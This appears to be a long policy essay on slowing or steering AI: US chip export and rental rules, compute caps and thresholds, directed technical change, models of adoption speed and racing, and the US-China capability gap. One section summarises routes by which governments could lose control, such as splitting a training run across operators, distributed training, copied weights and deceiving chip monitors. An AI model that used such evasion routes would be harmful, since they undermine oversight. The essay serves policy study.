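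By then, a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive had drawn wide attention to the case. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025, and that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had publicly complained about the delay. Nvidia had acted against its customer 17 months before the government did, although investigators need time to gather evidence and a company should not lose its business on suspicion alone.

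The department also had too few people. In August 2025 it had its worst backlog of export licences in more than 30 years, according to officials cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export*. Experienced staff had left, and important posts were vacant. The same office would probably have to run any new system of chip registers or location checks.

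### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies could avoid smuggling chips by using them abroad. The analyst Dylan Patel told ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that by January 2025 ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, and Patel thought much of it served Chinese firms.

That same month, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. It made exceptions for close allies and small orders, and limited how many chips most other countries could buy. It also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration never enforced the rule.

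Commerce addressed rentals in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who supplies advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to give a Chinese company computing power above a set limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The rule also covers companies from other countries under an American arms embargo, including Russia and Iran. It applies to data centres anywhere in the world, even where the chips are already installed. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

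The rule makes suppliers do much of the checking. They must ask foreign data centres who owns their customers. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if a data centre will not answer, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is American and its suppliers file monthly reports.

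The limit is far below frontier scale. At 40% of their maximum speed, 750 H100s would need more than a year to complete 10²⁵ operations. But the rule adds up only the chips in one data centre or in sites that share work. A customer could rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated operators and secretly train one model across all of them, and each operator would see only its own part.

The rule quickly affected business. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Samsung and TSMC halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences. It is too early to know whether Chinese developers will find other suppliers. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, which are much easier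 to move abroad than chips.

### The defence bill

Three bills would write tougher chip controls into law. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China and other countries of concern of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which is one step beyond the H200. Eastland reported on 4 December that the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues had earlier described an updated text with a permanent ban. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or stock monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The Match Act covers the machines that make chips. Under it, American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, and then apply American controls to those countries' companies.

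By 4 December, congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs had agreed to put all three measures into the annual defence bill. The final text had not yet appeared, and both chambers still had to pass it. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, so the measures have a much better chance than the FRONTIER Act, but they could still be dropped from the bill. In 2025 the Senate's version included the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority for advanced chips, but Nvidia and the White House got it removed.

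Industry's main argument against such controls is that they lead other countries to do without American technology. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as weapons for export purposes. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American export rules. He thinks the same thing is starting to happen with chips, because Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

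The satellite case is a warning, but Huawei's growth has several possible causes. China's government has spent years promoting domestic chips and would have strong reasons to continue even if Washington lifted every restriction. A count of chips also leaves out how powerful each one is. Still, the argument points to a difficulty for compute governance as a whole. Governments can control chips because few firms make them, but each restriction gives rivals another reason to build their own factories.

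### How long would a cap last?

A cap on training compute weakens as algorithms improve. Suppose a dangerous capability currently needs *M* times as much compute as the cap allows, say ten times. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, the capability will fit under the cap after log *M* / log *r* years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Tenfold margin lasts | Hundredfold margin lasts | Slowdown caused by a fixed cap |
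|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 56% |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 44% |
| Sixtyfold | 7 months | 1.1 years | 25% |

Nobody knows which row is right. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of threefold to sixtyfold a year, drawn from earlier research. The low figure is close to the main estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024), which used models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. The 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, so a tenfold margin could last from about 17 months to nearly four years.

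The sixtyfold figure is more speculative. It comes from Aaron Scher, a colleague of Barnett, who estimated in 2025 how fast later developers catch up with an existing capability. Better algorithms may explain only part of the fall, because later developers can also train on the answers of stronger models. But a regulator trying to stop a capability from spreading would have to worry about developers catching up by any method. The sixfold row is an illustration, slightly above the top of Ho and colleagues' interval.

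The last column of the table shows how a cap would affect the pace of development. Developers have roughly doubled the compute in their largest training runs every six months, or quadrupled it every year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, a year's progress is equivalent to a twelvefold increase in compute. A fixed cap would stop the growth in compute but not the gains in efficiency, so progress would slow from 3.6 doublings a year to 1.6. A cap would therefore slow the leading developers even after its safety margin had gone.

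These percentages assume that capability depends only on training compute and algorithms, and that algorithms would improve as fast under the cap as without it. Progress might slow further, because researchers often need large experiments to find out which ideas work. It might slow less if developers used their spare chips to run models for longer.

A government could lower the cap every year to keep the margin constant, but it would have to watch much smaller clusters. At the sixfold rate, a capability that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need about 5 × 10²² in three years. The 750 chips that would take more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations could perform 5 × 10²² in under two days.

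### Are thresholds measuring the wrong thing?

Some critics reject compute thresholds altogether. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Ansari quotes her as calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted". A small model trained on biological data might be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertising.

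Developers can also stay below a threshold without losing much capability. Ansari describes how a company could train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model that falls below the threshold. A law would cover the teacher if it applied to internal use as well as release. Further training of a finished model typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, so a rule would not cover it if that compute were counted separately, which the FRONTIER Act does not do.

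The shift towards using more compute when models run is a more basic problem. Recent models often work through a question at length before answering, and they do better with more time. A developer can therefore make a model more capable without further training, and a training threshold does not count this compute.

Defenders reply that a threshold is only a first filter. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use it to choose which models to examine, then use tests to decide what happens next. A company can also estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. European law allows for mistakes in both directions. The Commission can change the threshold and designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk.

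This answers Hooker well enough when crossing the threshold leads only to tests and reports. Her criticism is harder to answer when the threshold is a ban, because a cap stops harmless large models and allows dangerous small ones. Running models for longer is less of a problem for rules about chips themselves, because a company that needs a lot of computing power to run its best models still needs chips that officials can find and count.

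### How a government could lose control

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to dangerous AI development. He asks what could prevent governments from restraining AI later, even if they all agreed they should. He identifies 15 developments and rates five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult and four reversible.

He thinks the spread of chips is difficult to reverse. Most AI computing power is now in a fairly small number of large data centres, but smaller countries are buying more chips, and smuggled chips leave no proper records. Officials can lose control even while tracking most chips, if the untracked ones are enough for one large training run.

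Training across small sites could also make computing power harder to monitor. Developers normally keep the chips for a training run close together because the chips exchange data constantly. Newer methods let distant groups of chips work separately and exchange results only occasionally. In 2024, INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, was trained across several continents, with sites synchronising about every 38 minutes. The run took about 6 × 10²² operations, less than 1/150 of the European threshold, so it did not show that a frontier developer could train this way. If these methods keep improving, governments would have to watch smaller sites or look for suspicious patterns in internet traffic.

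Barnett thinks advances in algorithms are almost impossible to reverse because nobody can make researchers forget a published method. He says it is also almost impossible to undo the copying of a model's weights. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even an honest government could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Barnett therefore thinks governments must prevent the training of a catastrophically dangerous model instead of trying to contain it afterwards.

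The four reversible developments are the lobbying power of AI companies, states' refusal to accept inspection, a lack of credible penalties, and ways to deceive the monitors on chips. Politicians can change their minds about the first three, and engineers can improve the monitors.

Barnett's argument is strongest on copied weights, where the technical facts are clear. It is weaker on timing, because his definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes any model that could substantially help build a dangerous successor. AI models already write most of the code at leading companies, so some people would say such models exist today. Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return is, and concludes that governments should act early.

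He recommends location checks on new chips, controls on chipmaking equipment, research into monitoring, and a requirement that developers report what their models can do. He also wants governments to restrict direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would rent them from large data centres instead. He says these steps would cost relatively little today. That is plausible for location checks, but the sales restriction would make universities and small firms depend on a few cloud companies.

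The full restraint that these steps prepare for would be much more burdensome. Barnett thinks that holding AI back for more than a few months would probably require restricting research into better algorithms, perhaps with regular interviews of the researchers. In the United States, a ban on publishing such research would face the same free-speech objections that protected encryption code.

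## Can a government change the direction of AI instead of its speed?

A cap on computing power slows both useful and dangerous AI. A government could instead try to make protective AI more profitable to develop than dangerous AI, and leave the overall pace to the companies. Firms invent where they expect profit, so a government can change what they invent through taxes, subsidies and its own purchases. Economists call this idea directed technical change.

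### How profit directs invention

Suppose a firm is choosing between two research projects that cost the same. In simplified form, the return it expects from each is

expected return = *s* × *m* × *q*

where *s* is the chance of success, *m* is the profit on each unit sold and *q* is the number of units. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, described two forces that act on this return. The price effect rewards inventions that make use of something scarce, because their output sells for more. The market size effect rewards inventions that work with something abundant, because they have more buyers. The balance between the two depends on how easily people can substitute one thing for the other.

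A hypothetical carmaker would earn $1 billion from a successful new engine, whether petrol or electric. It has built petrol engines for decades, so it has a 20% chance of success with petrol and only 10% with electric. Petrol research therefore has an expected return of $200 million, against $100 million for electric, and the firm chooses petrol. A fuel tax that shifted $400 million of the possible profit from petrol to electric would change the expected returns to $120 million and $140 million, and the firm would switch to electric. If its work on electric motors later raised the chance of success to 25%, the government could drop the tax and the firm would still choose electric.

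Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, found the same result in a model of a whole economy. Temporary taxes and research subsidies can redirect innovation permanently if clean and dirty products are close enough substitutes. The best policy uses both instruments, and delay is harmful because it lengthens the later transition. In a 2009 version of the paper, they also said that regulation in rich countries alone might be enough if the products were very close substitutes.

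### What dearer fuel did to car patents

The best evidence comes from the car industry. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues followed 3,412 firms and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005 (*Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, 2016). They classed patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those for internal combustion engines as dirty. To leave out trivial inventions, they used only those patented in all three of Europe, Japan and the United States.

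Fuel prices differ between countries mostly because of tax, and carmakers sell in different markets. The researchers used where each firm had patented before 1986 to estimate how exposed it was to each country's fuel price. They could then compare how firms responded when fuel became more expensive in some markets but not others.

A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. Firms also tended to continue with what they already knew, and those with many dirty patents went on to produce many more. Firms whose inventors worked in countries with a lot of clean research produced more clean patents. Public research subsidies had no statistically significant effect, which surprised the researchers.

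In their simulation, clean knowledge would overtake dirty knowledge only well after 2030 if fuel prices stayed at their 2005 level. A permanent worldwide rise of 40% would bring the date forward to 2020. So the direction of research responds to prices, but a large change in direction requires a large and lasting price increase.

The result depends somewhat on how hybrids are classified. When Aghion and colleagues moved them from the clean category to a middle one for more efficient petrol engines, the effect of fuel prices on clean patents fell by a third and was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to the smaller number of clean patents left.

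Customers' values can also affect what firms invent. In *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*, Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues (2020) studied 8,562 firms in the car industry and found that those exposed to greener public attitudes were more likely to produce clean inventions, especially where competition was strong. A hospital or bank that insisted on well-tested AI might influence developers in a similar way.

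Guaranteed demand has worked in medicine. In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), the economist Amy Finkelstein studied American policies that made certain vaccines more profitable, such as a recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B. The number of clinical trials for vaccines against the affected diseases rose about 2.5-fold. She found no similar rise in earlier-stage research, so the policies seem mainly to have brought existing ideas to market.

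### Does American tax law favour automation?

Much of the argument about steering AI concerns whether it replaces workers or makes them more productive. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) argue that American tax law pushes firms to replace workers. They estimate that the effective tax rate on labour was 25.5% to 33.5%, while the rate on software and equipment fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform.

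Suppose a task costs a firm $100 if a worker does it, including $28 of tax, and $90 if software does it, including $4 of tax. The firm saves $10 by automating. But without the taxes the worker would cost $72 and the software $86, so automating uses more resources to do the same work. Acemoglu and colleagues call automation with such small gains "so-so".

They calculate that the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital, and that adopting them would raise employment by 4%. The gain in overall welfare would be much smaller, equivalent to 0.38% of consumption. If the government could not change those rates, they would recommend a tax of about 10% on using machines for tasks that people do relatively well. Firms would then automate such a task only if doing so cut costs by more than the tax.

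Later law first narrowed the gap and then restored it. Under the 2017 reform, firms could deduct the full price of new equipment in the year they bought it (bonus depreciation). The deductible share began to fall in 2023 and reached 40% in early 2025. From 2022, firms also had to spread deductions for research, including software development, over at least five years. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 made the full immediate deduction for equipment permanent and restored it for research done in the United States. It also gave some workers temporary tax relief on tips and overtime but left the general difference in treatment in place. The 5% estimate predates these changes, so it does not measure today's rate.

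Critics reject both the figures and the remedy. ITIF's *How MIT's "Work of the Future" Project Gets It Wrong* (2020) disputes the comparison between taxes on labour and machinery, and predicts that taxing machinery more would significantly lower wage growth. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* points out that a cashier replaced by a self-checkout machine can do other productive work. This objection is fair if cashiers find new jobs quickly. The case for an automation tax assumes that the labour market already leaves too many people without work, so each displaced worker is a loss.

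Neither side's proposals would affect frontier development much. At a corporate tax rate of 21% and an interest rate of 8%, deducting $100 at once instead of in five equal yearly parts is worth about $3. Ending bonus depreciation would therefore make AI chips roughly 3% more expensive for companies whose investment is growing far faster than that.

A tax on using AI would face a similar problem. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a tax that raised the cost by 10% would delay the fall to any given price by about 25 days. Petrol prices did not fall like this for the carmakers in the fuel study.

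### Public money beside $725 billion

Governments can also pay for the AI they want, but private spending is discouragingly large by comparison. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* gives the four companies' combined investment plans after their first-quarter results. The total is about $2 billion a day, though some of it pays for ordinary cloud services.

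| Public programme | Amount | Time the four companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| Seven AI research institutes of the National Science Foundation (2023) | $140 million | Under 2 hours |
| Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer (opened 2025) | £225 million | About 4 hours |
| Pentagon contracts with four frontier developers (2025) | Up to $800 million | About 10 hours |
| US federal AI research outside defence (mid-2020s) | Roughly $3 billion a year | A day and a half |
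| EU fund for AI "gigafactories", with some private money (2025 plan) | €20 billion | About 12 days |

In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, recommended raising federal funding for non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. That would match only 16 days of the companies' spending. The gap also tends to widen. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the past decade. At that rate, a flat public budget would shrink by 60% relative to that investment in a year.

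Public computing facilities let universities do research that no company would pay for, but most are too small to train a rival frontier model. Isambard-AI, for example, has 5,448 chips, which would need about a year and a half to complete 10²⁶ operations at 40% of their maximum speed. In October 2025 the US Energy Department announced a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, to be built with Nvidia and Oracle. It could train a large model if officials reserved enough of it for a single project.

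Governments have usually funded AI to spread it faster. The New Atlantis describes national strategies in Canada, France and Germany that aimed to move AI from laboratories into commercial use, and argues that they left little room to debate which uses the public wanted.

Governments, as customers, influence the details of AI models more than the direction of research. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A developer can adjust a model's answers to win such a contract without changing its research plans. The government also gave up some of its financial leverage that summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to supply federal agencies for a year for $1. The companies would lose almost no revenue if these deals ended, though they may value the goodwill and the chance of larger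 contracts later.

Public money has the most effect where companies spend little. A new $100 million programme would make little difference in the market for coding assistants, but it could employ several hundred researchers to develop better tests for dangerous capabilities. Operation Warp Speed also benefited from the government being the main buyer of the vaccines.

### Protective technologies first

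In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development as a principle for choosing what to fund. It means speeding up technologies that reduce danger and slowing those that increase it. Its supporters accept that somebody may eventually build a dangerous technology, and they try to have the protection ready first.

In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish three kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies make a risky product less dangerous. Better methods of inspecting a model's internal workings might do this for AI. Defensive technologies limit the harm a product can do, as vaccines do against engineered viruses. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk. For example, a model trained only to predict protein shapes might replace a general-purpose model in part of a drug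 company's work.

The Pentagon's research agency DARPA tried this approach in cybersecurity. It offered millions of dollars in prizes for AI systems that could find and repair faults in widely used software without human help. For the final round, in August 2025, the organisers planted 70 faults. The systems found 54 of them and repaired 43. They also found 18 real faults. DARPA had the teams publish their systems so that anyone could use them.

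But finding a fault is also the first step in exploiting it. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI project that found nearly a thousand weaknesses in Linux, the operating system on most servers, and drafted repairs for them. Such work makes people safer only if they install the repairs before an attacker finds the same weaknesses, and hospitals and small firms often take months to update their software.

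### Can training favour the useful side?

Redirecting innovation worked in the car study because clean and dirty engines were separate technologies, so improving a fuel injector did not make batteries cheaper. With general-purpose AI, by contrast, more training raises *s*, the chance of success, for both useful and dangerous applications. A subsidy for medical AI might therefore pay for a more capable general model that people could also use to design a pathogen.

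Safety research can also speed up AI development. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to control AI. The method uses people's ratings to train a model to behave as they prefer. It also made chatbots much more useful and helped to start the commercial race.

But developers can separate some harmful uses from beneficial ones, partly through their choice of training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. This greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject without lowering their scores on unrelated tests. The models were also resistant to learning the missing material from 300 million words or word fragments of further training. However, they could still use dangerous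 information supplied in a question, and they were very small by frontier standards.

Filtering suits dangers that depend on specialised facts. It is less promising for hacking, which depends mostly on programming and planning, the skills developers are trying hardest to improve. Separating useful abilities from dangerous ones is even harder for recursive self-improvement, because making a model better at coding is nearly the same as making it better at AI research.

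Governments can also influence who gets a capability first. Trump's order of June 2026 already provides for officials and trusted partners to see some models early. If those partners included the people who maintain important software, they could use a new model to repair faults before attackers had access to it. The developer would not need to separate attack from defence in training. However, general release would be slightly slower, because the repairs must reach users first.

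A government can therefore steer uses, data and access better than it can steer general capability. That may be enough if the main danger is a particular misuse. If the main danger is a general model that nobody can control, subsidies for good uses don't address it, and only research on control would count as protective.

### When slow adoption is best

Companies might still adopt AI too fast even if governments steered its development well. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model the best speed of adoption. Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows in advance whether the new technology will prove harmful, and if it does, some sectors cannot switch back. Schools that had reorganised their teaching around chatbots, for instance, might be unable to remove them even after seeing that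 pupils learned less.

Society learns by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. If *λ* is the yearly rate at which a hidden disaster would reveal itself, then after *t* years of calm

odds of disaster = starting odds × *e*^(−*λt*)

In the main example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without one, the probability has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best plan is to adopt the technology first where it could do the least damage and extend it to riskier sectors as confidence grows.

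If the old technology grows at 2% a year and the new one at 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows at 3.8%, it should take almost 60. Adoption should be slower when the new technology grows faster because its greater power also makes a disaster worse, while its long-run benefits are so large that a short wait sacrifices relatively little. In the version published in 2024, Acemoglu and Lensman say this holds only if the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity.

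In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms an election. The exact remedy is a separate tax for each sector, equal to the expected damage that firms ignore, but no government knows those amounts. A simpler policy would let low-risk sectors adopt freely and keep the technology out of the most dangerous ones until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, in their basic model, some rule of this kind always improves on leaving firms alone.

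The figure of 40 to 60 years is illustrative and depends heavily on the speed of learning. If a disaster would appear after two years on average instead of 20, and nothing else changed, their equation would give full adoption after 12 or 13 years. The figure also rests on the assumption that society learns at the same rate whether or not anybody uses the technology. If people discover its dangers mainly through use, a long wait teaches them little, and trials in a few sectors would be better.

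The model's most important assumption about the pace of AI is that the new technology keeps improving at the same rate however few sectors adopt it. The model supports caution about where people use AI, but it does not show that slowing research is worthwhile. It also leaves out dangers from AI systems that a company uses only internally.

### What delay would cost

The economist Charles Jones set out the other side of the calculation in *The AI Dilemma* (2023). In his simplest example, using AI raises incomes by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can stop at any time and keep what it has gained. Jones assumes that people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to their wellbeing, the best time to stop is after

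*T* = 1/*δ* − *v*/*g*

years, where *δ* is the yearly risk, *v* is the value of a year of life and *g* is the growth rate. This gives 100 − 60 = 40 years. By then people would be about 55 times as rich, but there would have been a one-in-three chance of extinction.

Few people would accept that gamble, and Jones shows that the answer depends heavily on how much people value extra income. If extra income matters less as people grow richer, in the way many economists assume, society should stop after about four and a half years, with a 4% risk. People who already have most of what they need would gain too little from another doubling of income to justify a greater risk of death.

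If AI also cut death rates, Jones finds that people should accept much higher risks, because they would be trading one danger to their lives against another. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to six million more deaths. If we count only people alive today, a one-year delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 0.07 percentage points to prevent as many deaths as it caused. Delay therefore makes sense for someone who thinks an extra year of safety research would reduce the risk by a full percentage point, but not for someone who thinks the risk is negligible.

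Jones's basic model excludes that research because it assumes the yearly risk stays the same however long society waits. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society always learns something by waiting. Their disagreement about pace therefore depends largely on whether people would use the time to learn, which cannot be determined from either model.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) suggests that faster growth could shorten the most dangerous period. In its model, growth makes the world more dangerous at first, but societies become willing to spend more on safety as they get richer. The result depends on governments and companies following through on that spending, and on safety research keeping up with a technology that improves several times over in a year.

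## Can one country slow down alone?

Jones, like Acemoglu and Lensman, describes a single society choosing its own pace. Real governments have to choose while rival governments are choosing too.

If the United States held back its developers and China did not, Chinese models would overtake American ones, and customers around the world would switch to them. Chinese companies would then decide which safeguards most people's AI had, and China's armed forces would get the best tools for hacking and planning. If Americans declined to build a dangerous system, somebody else would build it a little later, beyond the reach of American law. Americans would have lost income and influence without becoming much safer.

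The Trump administration makes much the same case for speed. In its July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, it argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. AI companies had encouraged this view. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after attending Trump's inauguration, telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War." Wang's company stood to profit from a race, though the argument could still be right.

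### What a race does to safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned the argument into a mathematical model. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

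A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At full enmity (*e* = 1), the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up can win only by reducing its safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Cutting precautions is therefore not worthwhile as long as the leader keeps to

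*s* ≤ Δ/*e*

With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 30%. If enmity falls by half, it can maintain 60%.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 1:

| Race | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% | 83% |
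| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, half enmity | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When nobody knows who is ahead, each of five teams has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it has less to lose by cutting precautions. The exception is when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many competitors.

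Information about capabilities also raises the danger in most cases, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to gamble. This is a reason against making AI companies more open, but Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Inspectors could help by confirming a company's precautions without publishing what its best model can do.

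The model has a single finish line and assumes that precautions always slow development, so its percentages are not forecasts. It supports only part of the case against slowing alone. A leader can make the outcome safer by taking precautions that delay it by no more than its lead, but if they delay it longer, a less careful rival could win.

### Do the fast inherit the earth?

The political scientist Allan Dafoe made a broader argument in 2015, which he called military–economic adaptationism. He argued that people in a particular company or town have choices about technology, but that over long periods military and economic competition limits what whole societies can choose. Societies that adopt powerful technologies become richer and stronger, and other societies copy them or fall under their influence, which can happen even if nobody wants it.

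For example, Japan's rulers restricted gunmaking from the seventeenth century, and for about two hundred years no foreign power took advantage of this. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan built a modern army and navy within a few decades.

*Technological Change and the International System* tested the link between competition among states and technology adoption over two centuries. Countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few states, and changes in concentration came before changes in adoption. This supports Dafoe's explanation of why states hurry, but it does not show what happened to slow adopters.

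Competition may also strengthen the state. Wang (2025), in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, compared the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore and concluded that leaders who saw a sharper AI rivalry invested more in their government's ability to raise resources, coordinate and gather information. All four governments were building up these abilities, so the comparison cannot show what a government that felt no rivalry would have done. If Wang is right, rivalry makes leaders less willing to slow AI but also leads them to build more of the capacity they would need to slow it.

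Dafoe's mechanism works over decades and harms countries that fall behind. A country that is already ahead can slow down for a while without falling behind, and how long depends largely on the size of its lead.

### How far behind is China?

Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models three to nine months behind the best American ones. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14.

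Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, have trailed closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on the index. But Epoch AI also reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, and at that rate a gain of 8 points would take about seven months rather than four.

Two figures can differ this much partly because developers release models months apart. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a lagging model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier leader. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 in June, and the best American model scored 148 the previous November and 153 in January. The Chinese model is seven months behind counting from November, or five counting from January. Fitting a smooth line to each country's scores avoids having to choose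 between them.

Estimates for hacking vary too. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June 2026, was similar overall to an American model from December 2025, but at hacking it was similar to one from February 2026. The British AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The gap was four to five months on narrow tasks and about seven on simulated attacks against whole networks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The institute gives the network result less weight because it tested fewer scenarios.

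Barry wrote in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind at hacking. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reported that CAISI's parent agency estimated the gap at about four months.

Percentage gaps between benchmark scores are less informative. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, against 83.4 for Anthropic's. Yet in late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on another index and the best American model 65, a gap of 28%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn that every benchmark is a product of its era. Once models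 can answer most of the questions, a better model has little room to score higher.

The gap also changes quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In November Tom's Hardware suggested the lag could grow to nine months because Washington had restricted chip rentals and American companies had made their models harder to copy. All these estimates compare released models, so they exclude any advantage a company has from models it keeps for internal use.

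### Spending a six-month lead

Let *L* be the leader's lead in months, and count its normal speed as 1. If the leader slows to speed *k* while its rival moves at speed *r*, the lead lasts

*L* / (*r* − *k*) months

as long as the rival is the faster of the two. A six-month lead therefore disappears after six months of full pause. At half speed it lasts twelve months, provided the rival's speed stays the same.

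| Leader's speed | Rival slows to 0.75 | Rival stays at 1 | Rival speeds up to 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full pause) | 8 months | 6 months | About 5 months |
| 0.5 | 24 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| 0.75 | Lead never disappears | 24 months | 12 months |

If the rival's speed stays at 1, the pause and the half-speed plan both gain six months compared with normal development. Half speed is probably better for safety research, because researchers can study new models as they arrive, while a full pause would leave them with the old ones.

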